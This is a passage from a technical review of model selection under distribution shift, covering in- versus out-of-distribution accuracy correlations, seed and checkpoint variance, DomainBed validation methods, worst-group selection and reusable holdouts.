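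Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, with rising lines under small shifts, vertical or falling lines under larger ones, and horizontal lines under extreme ones. They call this ordering informal, and Wenzel and colleagues' results give it little support. In those results, the correlations seemed almost unrelated to how much accuracy the models lost on OOD data. On DomainNet, the architectures' average error rose from 32–43% on ID data to 70–79% on OOD data, yet ID and OOD performance were clearly related. On Terra Incognita, the OOD error was similar, at 64–74%, but there was no useful relation. A large drop in accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign that validation has ranked the models wrongly.

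### Pooled seeds and fixed training lengths

Teney and colleagues argue that falling trends do occur in such data, and that earlier studies missed them because of how the researchers sampled their models.

They base their argument on their own Camelyon17 models. In nearly all of the ten pretrained copies, training the last layer for longer raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy. The copies also differed in their overall OOD accuracy. Training every model for the same number of epochs removes the variation that produces the downward trend, and when all the copies are plotted together, the differences between them hide whatever trend remains.

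To demonstrate this, Teney and colleagues replotted their own results. They left out the models that had been forced to differ from one another, kept only those trained for ten epochs, and combined all ten copies. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found.

An invented example shows how the correlation can depend on which models are compared. Suppose that a developer trains three copies of a network for four epochs and saves each copy after every epoch. In every copy, ID accuracy rises from 97.0% to 97.3% in steps of 0.1 points. OOD accuracy starts at 60% in one copy, 75% in another and 90% in the last, and falls by one point per epoch in each. Within each copy, the correlation is −1. Over all 12 models it is only −0.09, because the gaps in OOD accuracy between copies are much larger than the changes during training.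 If the developer looks only at the last epoch, the three models have the same ID accuracy and the plot is a vertical line.

In this example, a developer who chooses the training length by validation score loses 3 points of OOD accuracy. Choosing the wrong copy can lower it by 30 points, and the validation score doesn't help avoid that. The correlation within a copy is the right figure for deciding when to stop training, while the pooled correlation is more informative for choosing a copy.

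The new plot shows that this way of sampling can hide a falling trend, but not that it did so in the earlier study. Wenzel and colleagues varied the architecture, learning rate and data augmentation, and fine-tuned all the weights of the networks in their plots, whereas Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer. However, Wenzel and colleagues used only two training lengths, 10 and 100 epochs, so they could not have seen a decline during the first ten epochs. They accept that ID and OOD accuracy may trade off, but think this is uncommon unless someone has picked the test set to produce it. One dataset on which their design would have missed a trade-off is not enough to refute that view.

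Teney and colleagues similarly criticise studies that discard models with lower ID accuracy before looking at OOD accuracy. They cite a benchmark whose creators tuned every method for ID accuracy, got 98–99% for all of them, and reported no correlation with OOD accuracy. A rising or falling trend would have been hard to detect across such a narrow range of ID scores.

### Checkpoints within one run

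The studies disagree most sharply about checkpoints. Miller and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and found that the checkpoints stayed on the same line as the finished models (R² of 0.99). But Zhou and colleagues found low correlations between scores on standard and challenge sets across the checkpoints of language models.

Some of this conflict may come from the statistics the studies used. R² depends on the size of the differences between scores, so a few early checkpoints with very low accuracy can determine the result. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the scores, so the late checkpoints count for more if there are many of them. For example, a run might have 100 checkpoints. In the first ten, ID accuracy climbs from 40% to 85% in steps of five points, and OOD accuracy is always ten points lower. In the other 90, ID accuracy varies around 90% with a standard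 deviation of 0.2 points, and OOD accuracy varies independently around 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point.

For this run, R² is about 0.99, similar to what Miller and colleagues found, but Spearman's correlation is about 0.27, which would count as evidence for Zhou and colleagues' view. A developer would choose only among the 90 late checkpoints, where the correlation is zero.

The choice of statistic cannot be the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues also used Spearman's correlation for the standard sets, on the same checkpoints, and found correlations above 0.95. If the checkpoints had been too similar to rank, the correlations between MNLI and SNLI would have been low too. The simple model accounts for this if D varies much more on the challenge sets. If the checkpoints' ID scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, for example, the correlation is 0.95 when D has a standard deviation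 of 0.33 points and 0.32 when D has a standard deviation of 3 points.

The two studies tested very different shifts. Miller and colleagues tested their checkpoints on rebuilt test sets, images from another collection, foggy images and satellite photographs from later years. These test sets keep the task and most of the variety of the training data, much as the mismatched half of MNLI does. None isolates a single weakness as HANS does. The two studies agree on mild shifts, since Zhou and colleagues also found high correlations with the mismatched half. The satellite images also give some evidence about a harder test, where Miller and colleagues used accuracy in the worst region as the OOD score and R² was lower but still above 0.91.

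Another difference is that the ResNets began with random weights, while most of Zhou and colleagues' models were pretrained. Pretrained models can lose some of their advantage on OOD data during fine-tuning.

In Miller and colleagues' results for Camelyon17, the choice of checkpoint nearly doubled the R² between ID and OOD accuracy. With accuracies averaged over ten seeds, R² was 0.39 when they trained every model to convergence, 0.46 when they used early stopping on data from a different hospital, and 0.77 when they used early stopping on the ID validation set. They do not know why stopping by ID accuracy strengthened the correlation so much.

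Both studies include earlier checkpoints in their correlations, but a developer needs to rank the late ones. It would help to compute the correlations over only the last part of each run, with pretrained and randomly initialised models on the same tests. Until someone does, Miller and colleagues' result is good evidence that longer training moves a model along the line under mild shifts, but not that validation scores can be used to pick the best of the last few checkpoints.

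### How much of a validation lead is luck

When candidates are close together, much of the difference between their validation scores may be sampling error. Even the gain of 0.09 points that Jordan found for the best 15% of BERT-base runs on the paraphrase task MRPC could be due to chance. That group had 150 runs, and test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, so the standard error of the gain is about 0.06.

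Jordan's estimates imply that validation and test scores should be almost uncorrelated. Across runs, scores on the 1,725 test examples have a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the real differences between runs have a standard deviation of only 0.21. Variances add, so the noise has a standard deviation of √(0.80² − 0.21²), or 0.77. The validation set has only 407 examples, which raises the noise in its scores to about 1.6 points. The expected correlation is the real variance divided by the product of the two observed standard deviations, or 0.21²/(1.6 × 0.80), which is 0.03.

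BERT-large had a real standard deviation of 2.08 points, for which the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.72. With the same task and test data, validation works well for choosing a seed of this larger, less stable model but is almost useless for the smaller one.

Training length has a similar effect. After four epochs on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Jordan's image classifiers had an observed standard deviation of 0.56 points, and the real differences between seeds had a standard deviation of 0.52. After 64 epochs, these figures were 0.15 and 0.033. Seeds that score higher on one test set will therefore keep their advantage on new images if the networks are undertrained, but not if they are fully trained.

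For tasks with two classes, Jordan derives a formula for the amount of luck to expect. Suppose that a share q of all runs labels an example as positive. Suppose also that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among the examples that 30% of runs call positive, 30% really are. The probability that a random run is wrong about the example is then q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). The variance in whether a run gets it right is q(1 − q), which is half of that. If errors on different examples are independent, the variance in accuracy over n examples is therefore

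error rate/(2n).

Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the classes of CIFAR-10, and it predicted the spread between seeds closely (R² = 0.996). With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 validation examples, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.71 points. The best of ten equally good seeds would appear to be about 1.1 points better than average. If the validation scores in the ten-seed example had this much noise, the expected gain from choosing by validation would fall from 0.3 points to less than 0.1.

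### Examples that change together

Scores on challenge sets vary between seeds far more than this kind of noise can explain. To measure how much of the extra variation comes from examples that change together, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of accuracy into two parts. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the model is right about example i and 0 if it is wrong, so that accuracy is the average of the Cᵢ over N examples. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of terms, including each term with itself. Separating those two kinds of term gives

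Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ).

The left-hand sum is the single-example variance, which would be there even if every example changed independently between seeds. The right-hand sum is the covariance between examples. Zhou and colleagues estimated both for BERT over ten seeds. The table gives square roots, in points of accuracy:

| Test set | Total | Single-example part | Covariance part |
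|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched half | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Stress Test, numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| EQUATE, natural text | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, generated text | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

On HANS, the single-example part is even smaller than on MNLI, and covariance accounts for over 99% of the variance. EQUATE, a test of reasoning about quantities, has little covariance in the half taken from real texts and a great deal in the generated half, which suggests that the amount of covariance depends more on how researchers make the examples than on the skill they test.

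Zhou and colleagues also plotted the correlations between individual examples. These were low throughout MNLI, but on HANS they formed clear blocks, each containing examples from one template. The two examples with the highest covariance had similar sentence structures. In one, "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited" entails "The author encouraged the lawyer". In the other, "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager" does not entail "The senators supported the manager". Their covariance was 0.278, the highest possible with ten runs, so BERT must have classified both correctly in five runs and both incorrectly in the other five.

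Covariance reduces the amount of information in a test set. Suppose that every example has variance v and every pair has correlation r. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, each with covariance rv, so the formula becomes

Var(accuracy) = (v/N)(1 + (N − 1)r).

If the examples were independent, the variance would be v/N. The test set therefore gives only as much precision as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent examples, and this number is its effective sample size.

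If 1,000 items each have a variance of 0.25, the highest possible for a right-or-wrong answer, and a pairwise correlation (r) of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000/100.9, or about ten. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds is then 15.9 points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 independent items. Adding more items of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which is ten here.

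In the published figures, the total variance on HANS is about 230 times the single-example part, so its 30,000 examples are equivalent to roughly 130 independent ones. An average correlation of only about 0.008 between two HANS examples is enough to produce this reduction, because there are 450 million pairs. MNLI's 9,815 matched examples are equivalent to about 5,500 independent ones.

A small effective sample also weakens the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. In Miller and colleagues' experiment with altered copies of CIFAR-10 images, the fit had an R² of 0.66 when the test sets had only one or two original images per class and 0.94 when they had hundreds.

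### Whether covariance is measurement error

Much of the variation in models' scores on such a test set reflects real differences between them, so its low correlation with validation scores is meaningful. Jordan proves that the variance in models' true accuracy on a distribution equals the average covariance between two examples drawn from it. The single-example part of the variance in test scores is a sum of N terms divided by N², where N is the number of examples, so it shrinks towards zero as the test set grows. The covariance part has about N² terms, so it does not shrink. The variation that would remain with unlimited test data must come from real differences between the models.

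In the example with 1,000 items, the covariance corresponds to real differences between seeds with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.25), or 15.8 points, while the remaining noise has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points. The same seeds' scores on another 1,000 items of the same kind would correlate with the first set at 0.99. The test set therefore ranks the seeds very accurately on one narrow skill, even though as a sample it is equivalent to only ten independent items.

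McCoy and colleagues found that copies of BERT ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS sentences with the subject and object swapped. With 1,000 such sentences, a gap that large cannot be sampling error. Some copies had largely learned to handle the swap, and others had not learned it at all.

A real difference between models on one skill does not necessarily extend to another. Jordan's 1,000 ImageNet classifiers differed on sketches, on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions. The real standard deviation was 0.18 points on each of the last two. But a classifier's accuracy on sketches explained only about 0.1% of the variation on ObjectNet. It explained 14% on ImageNet-R, probably because that set also contains many sketch-like images. For every other pair of test sets, including pairs with ordinary ImageNet images, the share was below 1%.

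Whether to treat the covariance as error therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. For a developer whose users will write sentences like those in HANS, the differences between seeds are real and matter. A researcher may instead regard the 30 templates as a small sample of the sentence structures that could mislead a model. Then the choice of templates is a source of sampling error, and generating more sentences from each template does not reduce it.

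MNLI scores can therefore correlate weakly with HANS scores but much more strongly with an average over many skills. Suppose that the seeds in the ten-seed example are tested on 100 separate skills, and that D has a standard deviation of 2 points on each skill and is independent between skills. The average of D over the 100 skills then has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so the correlation with ID scores rises from 0.10 for a single skill to 0.71 for the average score. Choosing well would also gain much less, since the best of the ten seeds would be only 0.4 points above the average seed.

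## The case for choosing models on challenge data

Candidate models with nearly equal validation scores can differ widely in a particular ability, so a developer who needs that ability has reason to choose among them on data that test it. In the earlier example of ten seeds, choosing by validation score had an expected regret of 2.8 points of OOD accuracy. Choosing on OOD data would avoid that loss and lower ID accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

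That calculation assumes that the selection data measure the ability exactly and come from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, so the case depends on how much such selection has helped in experiments.

### Splitting a challenge set in two

Most challenge sets come as a single test set, with nothing set aside for selection. Zhou and colleagues therefore split each of theirs, using 80% to choose a checkpoint of BERT-base and 20% to test it. For comparison, they also chose checkpoints by accuracy on the matched half of MNLI's validation set and tested those on the same 20%. The table shows mean accuracy for ten of their twelve challenge sets, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets:

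| Challenge set | Chosen on MNLI | Chosen on challenge data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 41.1 (3.5) | 48.2 (2.6) | 7.1 |
| EQUATE, generated text | 41.3 (3.2) | 47.6 (1.9) | 6.3 |
| Word overlap | 59.9 (0.9) | 66.0 (2.7) | 6.1 |
| Antonyms | 62.9 (1.6) | 67.2 (1.8) | 4.3 |
| HANS | 61.6 (1.6) | 64.3 (1.5) | 2.7 |
| EQUATE, natural text | 60.1 (1.1) | 61.2 (1.2) | 1.1 |
| Negation | 55.5 (0.7) | 56.5 (0.8) | 1.0 |
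| BREAK-NLI (single-word swaps) | 95.3 (0.4) | 96.2 (0.3) | 0.9 |
| Spelling errors | 77.3 (0.4) | 77.4 (0.5) | 0.1 |
| Length mismatch | 81.9 (0.4) | 81.7 (0.3) | −0.2 |

The average gain over all twelve sets was 2.6 points, but most of it came from four of them. Selecting models on challenge data made almost no difference for spelling errors and length mismatch. D'Amour and colleagues found that, among seeds of BERT-large, scores on these two tests had the strongest correlations with MNLI accuracy. Selecting on challenge data helps less when the ordinary validation score is already a fair guide.

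The standard deviation across seeds fell on five of the twelve sets and rose on seven, tripling on word overlap. Zhou and colleagues had hoped that better selection would make results more stable. They conclude that noisy selection is only part of the problem, because different seeds lead to models that really differ in these abilities. Choosing the best checkpoint within each run cannot remove that difference.

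The developer can gain more by also choosing among runs. If the scores are roughly normal, the best of ten runs should be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. That would add 4 points on numerical reasoning, raising accuracy to about 52%, and 2 points on HANS, raising it to between 66% and 67%.

These gains are close to the best that a developer could hope for, because the two parts of a challenge set share their templates. A checkpoint that handles a HANS template in the 80% will usually handle it in the 20% too, but the sentences that users write will not follow those 30 templates. On EQUATE, which tests reasoning about quantities, the gain was 6.3 points on generated text but only 1.1 on text from real sources, which suggests how much shared templates might matter. The comparison also leaves out the MNLI accuracy of the checkpoints chosen on challenge data, so it does not show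 how much accuracy, if any, they lost on MNLI.

A challenge set that tests one ability may not help a developer choose a model for another. In Boglioni and colleagues' comparison of eight language models, the same model scored highest on both MNLI and HANS but lowest on SciTail. A developer who chose by HANS instead of MNLI would therefore still have picked the worst model on SciTail.

### Three selection methods in DomainBed

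Some developers have data from several sources, or domains, and want a model that works in a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed for this situation. It has seven image datasets, each with three to six domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others with 20 random hyperparameter settings, and chose among the results by three methods:

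- **Training-domain validation.** The developer holds out part of each training domain, pools these parts and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. This is the ordinary routine applied to several sources.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** For each hyperparameter setting, the developer trains one model per training domain, leaving that domain out, and scores the model on it. The setting with the highest average score wins, and the developer retrains with it on all the training domains.
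- **Test-domain validation.** The developer keeps the model with the highest accuracy on some labelled examples from the hidden domain. This is oracle selection, so it shows what selection could gain with ideal data.

Training-domain validation assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains, while leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that the training domains and the new one all come from a wider distribution of domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that nobody can test these assumptions in advance, and that a training algorithm is incomplete until its designers say how to choose its hyperparameters.

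They limited the oracle to the final checkpoint of each run, so it could not choose when to stop training. Its results may therefore be too low for lack of candidates, or too high because it uses data from the hidden domain. The whole study, which they repeated three times with new random choices, covered 14 algorithms and 58,000 models. These are the accuracies in the hidden domain for plain training, which minimises the average error on the pooled training data:

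| Dataset | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Average | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |

Oracle selection gained 2.1 points over ordinary validation (the gain is 2.3 in the paper's text) and helped all 14 algorithms, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. The choice of algorithm mattered less, since under ordinary validation the best of the other 13 algorithms beat plain training by only 0.9 points.

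### Where the gain comes from

With plain training, two datasets account for 90% of the oracle's gain over ordinary validation. On the other five, the oracle's results ranged from 0.2 points worse to 1.2 points better.

One of the two is Colored MNIST, which has artificial colours. The shape of the digit points to the right label in 75% of images. The colour does so in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. When the third domain is hidden, colour is right in an average of 85% of the training images, so a model that relies on colour beats one that relies on shape. The models selected by ordinary validation relied on colour and scored 10.0% in the hidden domain, while those selected by the oracle scored 28.7%.

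Oracle selection helped more in that domain with invariant risk minimisation, a training method that looks for features with the same relation to the label in every training domain. Ordinary validation chose models that scored 10.2%, no better than plain training, while oracle selection chose models that scored 58.5%. Training had therefore produced models that relied much less on colour, but ordinary validation did not select them. Even 58.5% is only 8.5 points better than guessing between the two labels, and well below the 75% possible from shape alone.

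Without Colored MNIST, the averages are 69.1% for training-domain validation, 67.6% for leave-one-domain-out validation and 70.5% for the oracle. The oracle's gain falls from 2.1 points to 1.4. Most of the remaining gain comes from the other dataset, Terra Incognita, which contains photographs of wild animals taken by cameras at four locations. Its shifts are real, and the oracle did better at all four locations, by 9.6, 7.2, 3.2 and 7.5 points. This is better evidence than Colored MNIST that selection on target data can matter in practice. It is also consistent with Wenzel and colleagues' finding that ID and OOD accuracy have no useful relation on this dataset.

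Good selection data matters more as a developer trains more models, because extra candidates help only if the selection score can pick out the good ones. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100 hyperparameter settings on PACS instead of 20, accuracy hardly changed under ordinary validation (from 85.5% to 85.2%) but rose from 86.7% to 88.0% under oracle selection.

### Why holding out a whole domain did worse

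Leave-one-domain-out validation resembles the real problem more closely than ordinary validation, yet all 14 algorithms had a lower average with it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report this but don't explain it. The results on Colored MNIST, which account for 62% of the deficit for plain training, suggest a cause.

Suppose the hidden domain is the one where colour indicates the correct label in 90% of images, so the two training domains are those where it does so in 80% and 10%. For each hyperparameter setting, the developer trains a model on one training domain and tests it on the other. A model trained on the 80% domain learns to predict the label that the colour indicates, so it is correct on only 10% of its test images. A model trained on the 10% domain learns to predict the opposite label, so it is correct on only 20%. A setting that trains both models well therefore averages about 15% accuracy,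 while one that trains them so badly that their predictions are random averages 50%.

The method would then prefer the setting that fails to learn. The final accuracies fit this account. When either of the two domains with helpful colours was hidden, the chosen models scored 50.0% and 50.1%, which is about chance. Models chosen by ordinary validation scored 71.7% and 72.9% in the same cases. They were trained on both remaining domains together, where the opposite colour patterns nearly cancel out and shape is the better clue.

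The held-out score comes from a different model than the one the developer will keep, because leaving out a domain changes what the model learns. The change is large with only two training domains. The problem is smaller when there are many domains and each makes up a small part of the data.

Outside Colored MNIST, the evidence against the method is weaker. On Terra Incognita, it did worse than ordinary validation for plain training but better for three of the 14 algorithms. Most of the deficit for plain training came from one camera location, where accuracy was 34.4% with the method and 49.8% with ordinary validation (standard errors of 5.6 and 4.4 points). On PACS, the deficit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8 in the larger search.

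### Choosing by the worst group

A developer may also want a model that works for every subgroup in familiar data. They would naturally choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, but computing it requires a group label for every validation example. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Idrissi and colleagues that worst-group accuracy on test data can fall by more than 20 points when researchers without group labels select by average accuracy instead.

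Yang and colleagues then tested whether other criteria avoid this loss. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. For six of the datasets, they compared criteria for deciding when to stop training, none of which used group labels. Their benchmark was an oracle that always picked the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy, so the differences are selection regrets. The table gives them in points for three of the criteria:

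| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 30.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| MIMICNotes (predicting death from clinical notes) | 19.9 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| CelebA (portraits) | 18.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 13.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 5.1 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
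| Average | 15.0 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the label the model predicts least accurately, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each label. Both require only the labels, which every validation set has. Selecting models by worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy gained 13.2 points on average. For comparison, the algorithm with the best results over all 12 datasets beat plain training by 8.2 points on these six.

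A small example shows why overall accuracy can do so badly. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients are healthy and 10 are ill. One model is right about all the healthy patients and half of the ill ones, so its overall accuracy is 95%. Another is right about 90% of each group, so its overall accuracy is 90%. The first model scores higher overall even though it misses half of the ill patients. Its worst-class accuracy is 50%, compared with 90% for the second.

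Worst-class accuracy can stand in for worst-group accuracy because each group in these datasets combines one label with one attribute, such as ill patients of one sex. The accuracy on a class is therefore a weighted average of the accuracies on its groups, so worst-group accuracy cannot be higher than worst-class accuracy. However, a model can do well on every class and still do badly on a small group, because a small group has little effect on the class average.

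The four datasets with the largest losses, from 13.7 to 30.9 points, are also the four in which Yang and colleagues found that one label was much rarer than another. On MetaShift, which has a spurious correlation but balanced labels, all three criteria did about equally well. Much of the loss from choosing by overall accuracy therefore seems to come from neglecting rare labels, which a developer can detect in ordinary validation data. These results strongly support choosing models by a measure of what the developer wants, but they are weaker evidence that doing so requires special data.

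Developers also have to decide which measure of performance on challenge data to use when choosing a model. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct. For example, an X-ray model chosen because it misses few ill patients in any group may raise more false alarms.

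### A separate domain for validation

Developers often have no labelled data from the site where they will use a model, but they may have some from another site that is not in the training set. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* sets out a way to use such data, with intensive-care records and chest X-rays from several sites. It compares ordinary validation, on data pooled from the training sites, with validation on data from one further site used only for model selection.

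In one of the paper's artificial tests, the researchers give the model an extra feature that copies the correct label but is sometimes wrong. In the version where the feature is most reliable during training, it is wrong in 0%, 10% and 20% of cases at the three training sites, 50% at the validation site and 90% at the test site. The validation site's error rate therefore falls between those of the training and test sites, as it might at a hospital somewhat like the new one.

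The effect on selection is easy to work out for two simple models. One relies entirely on the extra feature, and the other ignores it and is right 80% of the time everywhere:

| Model | Training sites | Validation site | Test site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the extra feature | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Ignores it | 80% | 80% | 80% |

As in the example of cows and camels, the model that relies on the misleading feature would score higher in ordinary validation and be chosen. The feature only has to be wrong in more than 20% of cases at the validation site for the other model to score higher there. If it were wrong in only 15%, choosing by scores at the separate site would lead to the same mistake as ordinary validation.

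The method therefore depends on whether the validation site differs from the training sites in the same way as the target does. With Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, a developer could choose a model using data from one of the two hospitals outside the training set and test it on data from the other. But the two hospitals also differ from each other, and the image classifier mentioned earlier was 11 points less accurate at one than at the other.

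Medical recordings also fall into natural domains, such as recording machines or age groups, and a developer could reserve one of these for choosing between models. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) collects datasets of recordings over time, including two in which a model identifies stages of sleep from brain activity. The domains are five recording machines in one dataset and four age groups in the other. With plain training, accuracy was 75.1% on familiar machines and 62.8% on an unfamiliar one. It was 72.5% on familiar age groups and 67.3% on an unfamiliar one. These drops confirm that the shifts are real, but they don't measure how much of the lost accuracy a better choice of model would recover.

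### A harder final test

A developer who uses challenge data to choose a model cannot also use it to get an unbiased final score. Csordás and colleagues want new datasets to include a validation set for generalisation, and they suggest making the final generalisation test harder than that set. Developers could then measure progress on the validation set, while a model that had only adapted to that set would do badly on the final test.

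Choosing models on challenge data would be a change of practice. COGS, SCAN and PCFG (a set of tasks on manipulating lists) have no validation set for generalisation. CFQ, in which models turn questions into database queries, does have one, but its creators recommend choosing hyperparameters on in-distribution (ID) data alone.

The proposal is simplest to carry out for the ability to handle longer sequences. A designer could train models on short sequences, validate on longer ones and test on the longest. For other abilities, Csordás and colleagues suggest collecting several datasets that pose the same problem, and using some for development and others for testing. That would avoid the weakness of splitting HANS at random, because a model could not benefit from being selected on the same templates that appear in the test set.

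Their own results on SCAN show how hard it can be to set the right level of difficulty. They trained models on action sequences up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. Both variants in the table encode the distance between words, and one also shares its weights between layers. The figures are medians of five runs:

| Longest sequence in training | Separate layers | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|
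| 22 actions | 20% | 20% |
| 25 actions | 31% | 71% |
| 26 actions | 61% | 100% |
| 27 actions | 100% | 100% |

When training sequences have up to 25 or 26 actions, the variant with shared layers does clearly better on the test. The test doesn't separate the two variants when the limit is 27, because it is too easy, or when the limit is 22, because it is too hard.

The hardest version limits the training sequences to 22 actions, which also removes some combinations of commands from the training data. These combinations make up 80% of the test set, so a model can fail because it has never seen a combination, even if it copes well with length. A harder final test has to be harder in the respect that the validation set measures, or it will penalise models for lacking an ability they were not selected for.

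## The case against choosing models on challenge data

When a developer picks the model with the highest challenge score, that score is too high on average, because part of the model's lead is probably luck. Ordinary validation scores have the same bias, but challenge sets are often smaller, and researchers often report challenge scores as evidence that a model has an ability.

### How far the winning score is inflated

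Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the sampling error in their scores is independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A test of 400 examples would produce about this much error if the models made their mistakes independently. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 83.7%. Choosing the winner does no harm, because the models are equally good, but its score overstates its accuracy by 3.7 points on average.

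The expected bias, in points, depends on the number of models and the size of the test:

| Equally good models | 400 examples | 1,600 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 |

The bias is smaller when the models differ in true accuracy. If their true accuracies also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of 20 scores on the 400-example test will be about 5.3 points above average. Half of that lead is real, so the developer gains about 2.6 points by choosing that model, and its score overstates its accuracy by the same amount.

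The simplest remedy, as in ordinary validation, is a separate test set. Zhou and colleagues held out 20% of each challenge set for testing, so the bias cannot explain their average gain of 2.6 points.

### Repeated use and the reusable holdout

The bias can be much larger when a developer uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated this with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

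The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, ignored the weakest, and let the best 500 vote on each example. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set. Chance alone accounts for this score. A random attribute's correlation with the label has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the attributes that passed the analyst's check had an average holdout correlation of about 0.015. These correlations add up to 7.6 over the 500 attributes, while the vote total has a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The expected holdout accuracy is therefore Φ(7.6/22.4), or 63%.

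Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which developers can consult only through an algorithm. In the version called Thresholdout, the developer asks for a figure such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It computes the figure on both the training set and the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training figure.
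3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 points, if a model scores 82% on the training set and 80% on the holdout set, Thresholdout will usually return 82%. The developer learns only that the two scores are close, which reveals very little about the holdout examples. If a model scores 95% on the training set and 80% on the holdout set, Thresholdout will return a score near 80% and use up one unit of the budget. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When 20 of the attributes did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

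The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of questions that reveal it can grow only with the square of the set's size.

The formal guarantee requires far more data than any challenge set has. For 20 models, a budget of five, an error of at most 4 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 35 million holdout examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, requires only about 2,100 if the developer fixes the 20 models in advance. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in the simulation.

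Thresholdout also needs to be adapted for challenge data. A model's accuracy on MNLI and on HANS will nearly always differ by more than 4 points, so almost every question would use up some of the budget. The developer could instead compare two parts of the challenge set, one open and one protected, since the theorem holds whatever the source of the first estimate. But a tolerance of 4 points is larger than most of the gains Zhou and colleagues found. For a short, fixed list of candidates, a second untouched set is simpler and more precise.

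Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose another simple remedy for oracle selection in DomainBed. They limited each algorithm to 20 queries, and they mention Dwork and colleagues' method of adding noise as an alternative.

### Claims about unknown data

If a developer used labelled examples of the challenge data to choose a model, the claim that it can cope with unfamiliar data is weaker than it sounds, even if the final score comes from examples that were not used to choose it.

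Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, use this argument to explain why they recommend choosing hyperparameters for CFQ on ID data. CFQ tests whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar parts. A model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then face "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" To measure how much the combinations differ, Keysers and colleagues use

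1 − Σ p^0.1 q^0.9,

where p and q are a combination's weighted shares of the training and test data. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no combination in common. Three types of network scored 97% to 99% on a random split and 15% to 19% on splits that made this difference as large as possible.

These difficult splits come with validation data from the same distribution as the test data, so hyperparameters tuned on the validation data can carry information about the test distribution. Such tuning can show whether an architecture can be made to generalise in one particular way, but not how well a model generalises to a distribution nobody knew about in advance.

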